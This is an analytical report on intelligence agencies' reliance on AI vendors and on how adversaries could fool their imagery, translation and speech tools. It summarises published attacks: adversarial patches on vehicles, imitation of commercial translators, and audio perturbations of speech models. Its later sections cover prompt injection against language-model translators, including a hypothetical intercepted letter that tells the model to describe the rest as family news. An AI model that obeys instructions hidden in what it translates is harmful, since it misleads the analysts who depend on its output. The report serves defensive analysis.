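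Hegseth made two threats that are hard to reconcile. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with it, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel a company to supply what national security requires. A customer with several good alternatives would have little reason to consider compelling one supplier. The government's later conduct also suggested that Anthropic was hard to replace. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February but said Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months, and a memorandum of 5 March gave the Pentagon's components 180 days to remove the company's products. On 4 March Michael was still exchanging draft contracts with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and wrote that they were "very close here".

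The designation is a severe measure that the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The statute Hegseth used defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. He also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, so the litigation split between two courts.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
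| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation while it hears the case |
| 27 August | The California court rules that the designation under the first statute was unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation under the second law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The judges disagreed about the government's motive as well as its powers. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Stanciuc reports that the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The majority left the President and the Secretary of War to weigh the risks. The Washington court had refused to suspend the designation in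 April, and was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will likely rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the September ruling stands.

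In May, Michael told CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He was right, but the Pentagon discovered its own reliance on one partner only after it had decided to drop that partner.

### The NSA and Mythos

The clearest evidence that Anthropic was hard to replace comes from the NSA, part of the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, although the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations because it considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for a wide release. One of Axios' two sources said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too.

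By May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model, officials told the New York Times. One reason was the chip shortage, since Mythos could run on older chips that the agencies already had. Anthropic and the government were also finalising a classified contract for the NSA that omitted the "any lawful use" wording and barred use of the model on Americans' data. The White House was thus ready to accept for an intelligence agency much the same kind of limit that the Pentagon had refused. Officials said the limit made little difference to the CIA and NSA because the law already tightly restricts their collection of intelligence about Americans.

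A month later the NSA lost some of this access anyway. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, citing national security, and the company had to pull back its newest models. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some analysts were told they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos. They had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme.

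The administration has since lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that an agency can lose a model without any decision by the vendor or action by an adversary. NSPM-11's rule against cut-offs covers companies and adversaries, but the government itself caused this interruption. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy that runs on a government network, so the analysts who lost Mythos 5 either used it through a service that Anthropic controlled or stopped because the government told them to.

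All this is good evidence that the NSA depends on Anthropic, but not that it uses Anthropic's models to read intercepts. The reported uses of Mythos are in cybersecurity. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that by August the agency was experimentally using versions of it to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An adversary who wants to distort an intelligence summary would need to know which model writes it, and for the NSA that is not public.

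### What the CIA and the NSA want from vendors

Both agencies have said they want more suppliers. In his April speech announcing AI "coworkers" for analysts, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency would not let "the whims of a single company" limit what it does with AI and wants to spread its business over several vendors, Defense One reports. He did not name Anthropic, but he was speaking six weeks after the ban.

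The CIA's plan for AI coworkers makes its choice of model more important. According to Defense One, the coworkers will be built into the agency's analytics platforms, and the CIA expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Today, an analyst who distrusts a chatbot can ignore it, but a coworker that flags trends and helps draft key judgments inside the standard software would affect far more reports. If the CIA used one model for all its coworkers, an error in that model could appear in reports on many countries at once. Ellis did not say whether the agency would run several models side by side or use one and keep the others in reserve.

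Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, went further in August, saying "We want access to all the models," but he would not say which ones the agency uses. "Access" might mean using a model through the company's own service or running a copy inside a government environment. Defense One points out that it might also mean receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. A model the agency uses only for such tests does not sort or summarise intercepts, so the NSA could have access to all the models and still send most of its intercepts to one.

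David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September that the agency was looking at how to use AI to "triage so much more" of what it collects (Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). An agency with so much to read may be reluctant to run every message through two or three models when one is enough.

Ellis, Michael and the Pentagon's announcements all give the same reason for diversifying, which is that a vendor might refuse to cooperate or impose unwelcome terms. A second contract solves that problem well even if the second model sits idle, because the agency can switch when it needs to. But an idle model cannot help catch a false message, so diversifying protects against deception only when more than one model checks the same messages and the models do not all make the same mistake.

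Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, came closer to this second concern when she told DefenseScoop that having several models lets users compare answers and "start to appreciate that not all these systems work the same way". She also wanted the Pentagon to train people against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Users can compare answers to questions they type themselves, but this is less practical in triage, where no person reads most of the messages.

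### Measuring the dependence

A simple count of vendors treats a model that handles most of the work and a model that almost nobody opens as equals. Economists who study market concentration have a better measure. Let *s* be each supplier's share of use, written as a fraction. The effective number of suppliers is

N = 1 / Σs²

where Σ means adding up the squares for all suppliers. If three suppliers have equal shares, the formula gives exactly 3. Suppose instead that one handles 80% of the work and two others handle 10% each. The squares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.66, and 1/0.66 is about 1.5. An agency with these three suppliers is about as concentrated as if it had one and a half equal ones.

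The sum of the squares is also the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of work went to the same supplier, which in this example is 66%.

| Shares of use | Effective number of suppliers |
|---|---|
| One supplier with 100% | 1.0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.5 |
| 80%, and seven suppliers sharing 20% equally | 1.5 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.6 |
| Eight equal shares | 8.0 |

Adding five more suppliers to the 80-10-10 case barely changes the effective number of suppliers if the leader keeps its 80%. With that share fixed, the effective number cannot rise above 1/0.64, or about 1.6, however many small suppliers the agency adds. To reduce its dependence, the agency has to move work away from the leader.

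The result also depends on what counts as a supplier. Suppose an agency sends 40% of its work to a GPT model through OpenAI, 40% to the same model through Microsoft, and 20% to Gemini. Counting by contract gives an effective number of 2.8 suppliers. Counting by model makes the shares 80% and 20%, which lowers the number to 1.5. An official worried that a vendor will withdraw should count by contract, and one worried about deception should count by model.

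A total for the whole government can also obscure each agency's dependence on its own supplier. If two agencies do equal amounts of work and each uses a different model for everything, the combined figure is 2, yet each agency depends entirely on one model. An adversary who wants to deceive just one agency therefore has to fool only that agency's model.

The agencies have not published how much of their work each supplier's models handle. The number of GenAI.mil users per model would help a little, but it would be a poor guide to intelligence work because triage software can put millions of messages through one model with only a few people logged in. The share of messages each model processes, broken down by agency and task, would be more useful. Warren asked in her letter how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a given purpose and what tests it runs to compare the models' accuracy.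 Outsiders would learn much more from the answers than from another list of signatories.

The public record supports a figure only for GenAI.mil before 31 August 2026, when the effective number of suppliers was exactly 1. It can now be as high as 3, but is probably lower because Gemini had a head start.

### Allies and rivals

America's allies use many of the same vendors. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Axios. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system for its military headquarters in 2025 and later that year ordered an isolated cloud with AI tools from Google. The Associated Press reported in early 2025 that Israel's military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's and OpenAI's products during the war in Gaza, partly to transcribe and translate what it collected through surveillance.

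These countries depend on the vendors and, to some extent, on Washington. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. American export controls could have a similar effect on an ally, which would have less influence over the decision than the NSA had in June. Allies also share intelligence, so if two of them process the same false message with the same model, each may take the other's report as confirmation.

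China's armed forces have reportedly turned to open-weight models instead. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta replied that its terms forbade military use, but it could not take the weights back. Later reports described Chinese military interest in DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. A military that holds the weights cannot lose access as parts of the NSA did. But American intelligence can download the same weights and test its deceptions on them in advance.

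## Imagery analysis tools built by vendors

Agencies also buy AI tools that analyze images. An adversary controls the input to these tools less than it controls a typed message, because a vehicle appears as a small group of pixels in an image taken from far above, at an angle and in weather the adversary didn't choose. Field tests suggest that these conditions protect an agency more than keeping its model secret does.

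### From the satellite to the analyst

When a satellite photographs a military vehicle park, for example, the operator first corrects the raw data for colour and distortion and matches it to map coordinates. Software then cuts the image into tiles a few hundred pixels across, because a whole satellite image is too large for most models.

A vendor's model is usually used at the next step. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. (A segmentation model instead labels every pixel as vehicle, road and so on.) The system discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, an adversary only has to lower a truck's score to 0.49 for the system to discard its box.

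More software then ranks the remaining detections or compares them with older images to find changes. Markham (2026), the deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), estimated in testimony to Congress that automated tools of this kind do about 30% of basic analytic work. Finally, an analyst sees the result. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a screen that shows potential targets in yellow boxes, where a person confirms or rejects each label.

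As with message triage, the main danger is a missed item. If the tool doesn't draw a box around a truck, no analyst reviews it, because nobody has time to search all the remaining images. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery.

Some products reach their readers without human review, which leaves any checking to the reader. NGA discloses this by putting a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around them. Its director said in 2025 that commanders and the President can tell from the border that no human hands have touched what they are looking at (Freedberg, 2025, Breaking Defense).

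### Maven

The best-known American system of this kind is Maven, a name used for both NGA Maven and Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work, and NGA took over its imagery side in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. NGA Maven finds and identifies objects in images and video. Maven Smart System, a platform by the contractor Palantir, displays those detections on a map with other intelligence and helps commanders choose and strike targets. The platform's language features ran on Claude before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

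Markham said NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users in March 2026, working through more than 40 military software tools, and credited it with "millions of detections". A year earlier, MeriTalk had reported 20,000 users and 35 tools. Maven Smart System, which is larger, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some users twice.

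The Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Analysts who once worked with separate systems may now all see the same detections, including the same mistakes.

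The detectors' builders are harder to identify. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then became the main contractor, with a contract ceiling that has passed $1 billion. Palantir supplies the platform, but CSIS credits NGA with producing the computer-vision models. Neither CSIS nor Markham says how many contractors worked on those models. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered the platform's administration to move from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The move may further separate the people who run the platform from the people who know the detectors.

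Officials mostly describe Maven's performance in terms of speed. Markham told Congress that it had cut the time needed to find an object by as much as 80%. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. These figures don't measure how often the detectors miss objects. NGA's scheme for accrediting imagery models does cover accuracy, as well as reliability and security.

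### Foundation models for satellite imagery

Traditional detectors look for a fixed list of objects, but newer models are more flexible. *Earth AI* (2025), a paper from Google, describes a family of imagery models with three main parts. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers that summarise its content. A vision-language model answers written questions about the picture, and an "open-vocabulary" detector searches for whatever object the user types in. Google trained the models partly on captioned images from the web.

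At least one company offers these models for classified work. Vantor (2026), the satellite company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, announced in February that it could install Earth AI's imagery models in air-gapped government environments and fine-tune them there on a customer's images. Vantor (2026) reported a month later that it had used the models in its monitoring product, Sentry, to assess tornado damage in Indiana. Both accounts come from the vendor, and in the February announcement Vantor did not name any intelligence agency that has installed the models.

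In one use that Vantor describes, an analyst submits a picture of an object, and the software uses the encoder's numbers to find similar objects in a large collection of images. Vantor calls this an "initial coarse filter" to apply before better models or people look more closely. This use is especially relevant to deception because if the filter misses a camouflaged launcher, the later stages never receive it.

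Developers other than Google make such models too. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also cites Clay, an open-weight model.

### What the tools have in common

Two imagery products with different names may start from the same model because labelled overhead images are scarce. In *ARMOR*, a study of protecting aerial detectors, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) note that a new site typically yields only hundreds of labelled images. Developers therefore often take a model trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tune it on overhead images.

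The published experiments follow this pattern closely. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) started with YOLOv3, an open detector trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They fine-tuned it on COWC, a public set of overhead images of cars. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also started from COCO, but with a different detector, Faster R-CNN. They fine-tuned one model on COWC and another on xView, a public set of satellite images showing 60 types of object, which NGA helped assemble.

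It is much less certain that the agencies' own tools share these components.

| Component | Public evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Vantor offers Google's models for air-gapped use | Intelligence agencies run them |
| Open-weight detector | Researchers build aerial detectors from YOLO and Faster R-CNN | Maven's detectors descend from the same models |
| Training set | NGA helped to assemble xView | NGA's current models learned from it |
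| Satellite images | NGA gives more than 400,000 users access to commercial images | Adversaries can obtain images from the same satellites |

The last inference is probably the safest, since these companies sell to many customers. The second and third are weaker than they look. Small developers tend to use public models because data is scarce, but NGA says that Maven has generated millions of data labels, so Maven needs public material less than a university laboratory does. Its detectors might have started from a public model and changed a lot since.

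### Field tests of printed patches

Most physical tests use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that researchers compute to lower a detector's score and then place on or near an object. Du and colleagues ran one of the first such tests from the air. They had complete access to their detector, including its weights. They photographed a side street from a height of 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres, then computed patterns for each place. While computing each pattern, they varied its size, rotation and brightness to prepare it for real conditions.

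Researchers put paper patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars, and also laid strips on the ground around a car. In videos of the cars, the detector's average score for a car fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the placement. The strips worked better than the roof patches when the researchers pasted both into digital images, but worse on a real street. Digital benchmarks can therefore be misleading, since an attacker who trusted them here would have chosen the less effective method.

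The researchers knew the exact model and had photographs of the exact place, advantages a real adversary might lack. They tested only computed patterns outdoors. In their digital tests, random patterns on the roof lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, so part of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof.

Five years later, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reported new digital experiments. Its physical results, however, match Du and colleagues' figures, down to the number of video frames, and its table of those results cites the earlier paper. The two papers therefore count as one field test.

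Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, got the opposite result. They fixed patches 1.2 metres square to a Jeep and filmed it in the Californian desert, mostly from a drone at about 120 metres. They had computed the patches with full access to four detectors, and the patches worked well in digital images, but the researchers found no frame in 22 videos in which a patch worked as intended.

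The researchers suspect that scale was the problem. Printing was not, because the patches worked moderately well in close-up phone pictures. They had computed one patch to fill 160 pixels of a satellite image, or 48 metres on the ground, but printed it about 40 times smaller. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. They prepared only one of their patches for changes of scale, which Du and colleagues did routinely, and they flew higher than Du's team. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement between the results. The RAND test also used weak detectors. Its xView model scored 0.05 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.28 for the winner of the public xView contest.

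A more recent study helps to separate height from other factors. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated drone pictures of vehicles carrying a two-metre decal, using only colours that a real printer had produced. Against one segmentation model, the success rate depended heavily on the view:

| Condition | Success rate |
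|---|---|
| Camera almost overhead, 19 to 30 metres up | 69% |
| Camera almost overhead, 50 to 63 metres up | 4% |
| Within 10° of straight down, all heights | 29% |
| More than 60° from straight down, all heights | 0% |

Object detectors were harder to fool. Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal optimised for the attack with an unoptimised decal of the same size. Against four detectors, the optimised decals raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the unoptimised ones, so the attack would have looked considerably more effective without this comparison.

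They then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances that imitated the simulated heights. The attack succeeded in none of the 21 usable pairs of pictures. This doesn't rule out the simulated success rate of 12.1%, because even an attack with a true success rate of 13.3% would fail 21 times in a row in about one in twenty such experiments (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). Shrestha and colleagues also cite Woo and Lee as independent support for a gap between digital and physical attacks, but this counts Du and colleagues' field test twice.

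The attack worked much better when the researchers knew the exact picture in advance. An unrestricted digital pattern computed for one frame made the model lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels in areas the pattern did not cover. A single pattern that had to work on many frames made it lose only 6.5%. An army can't know exactly which frame a satellite will take, so it would have to use the less effective kind.

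Wang and colleagues are more worried about aerial patches because, they argue, a patch on a car roof is easy to install and rarely hidden from above. However, their main experiments used a fixed camera overlooking a street, where height and angle hardly change. They also found that training a detector with random patches on the cars and blacked-out backgrounds can make it more resistant. This raised its confidence under attack by up to 0.32 compared with earlier defences, and tests with printed patches confirmed the improvement.

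None of these experiments attacked Earth AI. The closest result comes from Shrestha and colleagues' tests on CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary segmentation model that outlines whatever the user describes in words. The comparison decal alone defeated it about a third of the time. A flexible model may be easy to mislead with ordinary markings, but tests on one older research model are weak evidence about a commercial product trained on satellite images.

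### Why a satellite is harder to deceive

Each pixel in the sharpest commercial satellite images covers a square of ground about 30 centimetres wide, so Du and colleagues' roof patch would span about four pixels by three. They designed the pattern at 200 by 160 pixels, and a satellite image would lose nearly all of its detail. Even a patch only 40 pixels wide in the image would have to measure 12 metres on each side, and an army with that much material could cover the vehicle instead. Hartnett and colleagues similarly say that a patch is interesting only if it works better than cheaper camouflage.

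This protection is weaker for drone imagery, which Maven also uses, because drones fly closer. Government satellites may capture finer detail than commercial ones, which would preserve more of a patch but also show more of the vehicle.

Bad weather can weaken a patch, but it can also make detectors less accurate when there is no patch. In Du and colleagues' digital tests, simulated rain, snow and fog reduced the roof patch's average effect in the street from 71% to 62%. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, similar simulated weather cut a detector's accuracy on images without patches from 56% to 34%.

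A satellite operator can also photograph a site repeatedly, and Vantor says its satellites can revisit a place up to 15 times a day. If a deception worked 90% of the time and each pass were independent, it would survive all 15 passes about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The passes are not independent, because the same detector examines the same camouflage each time, but changes in angle and shadow still give the agency extra chances to detect the deception.

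Other sensors are probably the stronger protection. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud and is unaffected by the colours of a printed pattern. A thermal infrared camera records heat, so it may show a recently driven truck whatever is on its roof. Maven Smart System can combine such sources, and the US command for the Middle East connected 179 data sources to it in 2024, according to CSIS. However, this helps only if the agency has pointed a second sensor at the right place. Agencies often do that because of a detection in an ordinary image, so they may never check a truck that the first model missed with another sensor.

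An adversary who wanted to deceive several sensors would do better with old-fashioned decoys, such as a full-size dummy tank with metal reflectors and a heater. It could still use public models to improve the design, by buying a satellite image of its decoys and running open detectors on it to see which ones pass for tanks. But each revision would require rebuilding the decoy and waiting for another clear satellite pass, whereas a deception unit can test a new draft of a false message in seconds.

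## Translation and speech tools built by vendors

Most intercepted calls and documents are in foreign languages, and software, much of it supplied by vendors, usually sorts them before any linguist does. An adversary has more control over this material than over a satellite image, because its own people write the documents and speak on the calls.

### From the recording to the analyst

Suppose the NSA records a phone call in Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages, in which a man says that a truck will reach the old quarry on Thursday. The call might go through five steps before an analyst sees anything:

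1. Language identification labels the call as Pashto, so that the right tools process it.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into Pashto text.
3. Machine translation turns the text into English.
4. Keyword search looks for terms that interest analysts, such as "quarry".
5. A language model summarises or ranks the calls that matched.

The order varies, and some tools translate speech directly into English text. For scanned documents, software first has to convert the picture of each page into digital text. The translation company LILT describes this step in *Adaptive Neural Machine Translation Solution OCR Research and Domain-Adaptation Scaling Prototype*, its summary of a Navy project.

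The NSA had much of this chain long before ChatGPT. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), an internal NSA memo that later leaked, describes a platform designed to index a million pieces of intercepted audio a day and identify the language, dialect and speaker. Analysts could search calls for words such as "detonator". The first version of the search tool used commercial software from the startup Nexidia.

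An early error can cause every later step to miss the call. If the software mistakes Pashto for another language, the wrong recogniser will produce nonsense. If the recogniser replaces the word for "quarry" with a similar-sounding one, the translator may still produce a fluent English sentence, but without the word "quarry". In either case the search finds nothing, the summary omits the call, and no linguist listens to it.

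*When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025), a study of systems that chain recognition and translation, suggests that such errors arise mainly because a recogniser has information about how words sound but has less than a translator about which words belong together. Giving the translator several candidate transcripts significantly improved the results. An agency could do the same, but every call would need more computing.

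Small error rates compound along the chain. If each of the first four steps independently handled the important word correctly 90% of the time, the word would get through all four correctly about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This helps an adversary who wants to hide a call, since one failed step is enough, but hinders one who wants to plant a false message, which has to get through every step with its meaning intact.

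Without the software, most recordings would go unexamined. In the NSA's *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011), an analyst wrote that the agency had too few language analysts to process everything it collected, so it did not know how many wrongdoers it had overlooked.

### The tools that agencies buy

The translation company SYSTRAN has the longest public record. Bostad wrote in *Machine Translation at NAIC* (1995) that the US Air Force's National Air Intelligence Center had used machine translation for more than 30 years and that many people associated it with SYSTRAN's Russian system. The center also gave SYSTRAN a five-year, $10 million contract to develop translation software for the intelligence community, according to Aviation Week's *SYSTRAN SOFTWARE INC*. SYSTRAN (2011) still named the US intelligence community as a customer, and the contract database Starbridge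 lists government orders for its software and maintenance from 2022. These sources don't show whether agencies use SYSTRAN on intercepts today.

Software bought by one agency can spread to others. The NSA's *Machine Translation Success Story* (2003) describes how the NSA learned that the CIA had obtained new Arabic translation software, which a foreign firm had developed over seven years. Such software usually had to pass a slow and costly code review first. Such a review can find malicious code, but it will not show which sentences the software mistranslates.

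LILT is the clearest current example. In February 2026 it announced a contract with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to translate text, video and audio across the military. DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use* reports that the price was not disclosed and that an Army institute had already used the platform to translate an 11-month officers' course in a few weeks. Course material is much easier to translate than an intercepted call and is not written to deceive the translator. The evidence for intelligence use comes mainly from LILT itself. LILT (2022) listed the intelligence community and America's "Five Eyes" intelligence partners as customers and said that its software works on air-gapped networks. Inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award* describes an Air Force research award that paid LILT to combine its translator with speech recognition and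 adapt both to difficult speech. It is reasonable to infer that some agency uses LILT on intercepts, but no agency has confirmed it.

The FBI, which belongs to the intelligence community, discloses a little more. MeriTalk reports that the bureau's high-impact AI systems, those that significantly change its operations, include language translation. All but one of these systems came from vendors the FBI did not name, and none had completed the required risk management steps by early 2026, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. Katie Noyes, the bureau's AI chief, said in August that it builds its AI applications to "plug and play" different models, which it often gets through cloud companies (FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026)). If its translation tools work this way, the model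 inside them could change without any public sign.

Whisper, OpenAI's open-weights speech recogniser, is free and runs without an internet connection. It would be an obvious choice for a classified network, but there is no clear public evidence that an American intelligence agency uses it. General language models can also translate. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov's skill in relevant languages and dialects, but agencies have not said how much translation they have moved from specialised tools to general models.

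### Imitating a commercial translator

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, conducted an early test of whether an adversary can practice attacks on a substitute model. They attacked the public translation services of Google, Bing and SYSTRAN without access to their internal workings.

The researchers first built an imitation of each service. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations, and trained their own model on the pairs, a form of distillation. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. They compared quality using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. Each imitation came within 0.6 points of the original on news text, and an imitation of Google's Nepali-to-English service came within 0.1.

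Wallace and colleagues also ran the experiment on translation models they had trained themselves, to see how much an imitator needs to know about the target. The imitations worked even when their architecture and training sentences differed from the target's. Their outputs were closer to the target's than the outputs of two models trained on identical data from different random starting points were to each other.

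The researchers had the weights of their imitation models, so they could calculate which changes to a sentence would affect its translation most. In one test they altered a few words, usually about a tenth of the sentence, to change a chosen word in the translation to its opposite. In another they replaced as many words as possible with nonsense while keeping the translation the same. They then sent the sentences that worked on the imitations to the real services.

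| Result | Google | Bing | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped word: success on the imitation | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Share of those that also worked on the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Nonsense: success on the imitation | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Share of those that also worked on the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the success rate for all attempts to flip a word, which was about 19% for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for SYSTRAN. These odds are poor for an adversary with a single chance, but one who can prepare many messages and needs only a few to work might accept them. In one example, changing 100°F to 102°F in an English sentence led Google to translate the dangerously hot temperature as a mild 22°C instead of about 39°C.

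The most worrying result for an intelligence agency was that a short string of odd words could make Bing leave text out of a translation. In 76 of 100 test sentences, Bing dropped the string and everything after it. A reader of the German translation would have seen fluent text with no sign that the end was missing. The researchers tested this attack only on Bing.

The imitation was useful but not essential. Attacks the researchers prepared on an ordinary translator trained on public data worked on Google's translator 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks prepared on the imitation.

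Wallace and colleagues also tested a defence in which the service generates 100 alternative translations and returns a good one that will mislead an imitator's training. In one setting, this lowered the imitation's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8. The share of nonsense attacks that transferred fell from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on the setting. That share probably could not have fallen to zero, since 11.5% of attacks transferred even between two translators trained on separate halves of the same data. The defence also requires extra computing for every translation, and it does not protect an open-weight model, because an adversary who can download the weights does not need an imitation.

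The attacks targeted English-to-German translation, whereas American agencies mostly need translation into English. The services have also changed a lot since April 2020. The study is good evidence that an outsider could once build a useful stand-in cheaply, but its success rates do not apply to current tools.

### Text that a model obeys

A traditional translator treats every sentence as something to translate. A general language model also follows instructions, which leaves it open to prompt injection.

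Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested prompt injection on systems from that year's main machine translation competition. Before each question, they added an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. General models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, answered 46% of the time. Language models fine-tuned for translation did so 26% of the time, and commercial online translators 14%. Another AI model judged the outputs and labelled about 6% as answers even without the instruction, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

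The test is old by the standards of language models, and newer ones probably resist such a blunt instruction better. None of its language pairs involved translation into English. Still, it suggests that an agency takes on a new weakness when it replaces a specialised translator with a general model. An intercepted letter could include a sentence telling the model to describe the rest as family news. An analyst who read only the English would not know about the sentence, but a linguist reading the original would notice it at once.

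Speech tools have a similar problem. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes a short sound that made Whisper translate a recording when the user had asked for a transcription. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), a single sound placed at the start of many different recordings made the model return empty transcripts. An empty transcript would hide a call from keyword search, but software could easily catch this by flagging any long recording that produced no words.

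A false translation is harder to notice. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to recordings so that Seamless, a family of speech translation models, would translate them as a sentence the researchers chose, such as "Shame on you." The main Seamless model gave the chosen meaning in English in 52 of 60 tests with moderate noise, and in 32 with the faintest noise. The researchers call the changes imperceptible, but with moderate noise their own measure of sound quality fell to about 1.4 on a scale that runs to roughly 4.5, so a listener would probably hear that something was wrong. They also composed music that the model translated as the chosen English sentence in 9 of 10 tests.

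Liu and colleagues had access to the weights of the models they attacked, so their results do not show that an adversary could succeed by developing the attack on a substitute model. Phone networks also compress sound, which might remove some of the added noise.

Questioning a model in another language may not help an analyst either. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that describe pictures in several languages. When the researchers altered a picture to disrupt the description in one language, the descriptions in all the others got worse too.

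The deception unit in the invented example would not need any of these tricks for its false logistics messages, because it would want the agency to translate them accurately.

### Rare languages, dialects and codes

Translation and speech tools are least reliable in languages with the least training data. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of searching in one language for material in another, discusses MATERIAL, an American research programme that covered nine less-studied languages, including Pashto, Somali and Tagalog. Search success depended much more on how much training data existed for speech recognition and translation than on how similar the two languages were. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2025) reports that the abilities of more recent language models also vary substantially between languages.

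Short words make the search harder still. *End-to-End Open Vocabulary Keyword Search With Multilingual Neural Representations* (2023) explains that software misses short words more often and also finds them where nobody said them. Its search model did significantly worse in Pashto than in the other two languages tested, partly because more than half of the Pashto search terms had fewer than five letters.

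Translation and speech tools can handle a dialect badly even when the language has plenty of written text. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, found that existing language models could process standard Arabic but not spoken dialects. Few transcripts of everyday Arabic conversation exist online, so the unit trained its own model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Most public models were not trained on such data, so an adversary would find it difficult to practice an attack on a similar model. Gaining this protection did serious harm, because the unit got the data by recording many people whom nobody suspected of a crime.

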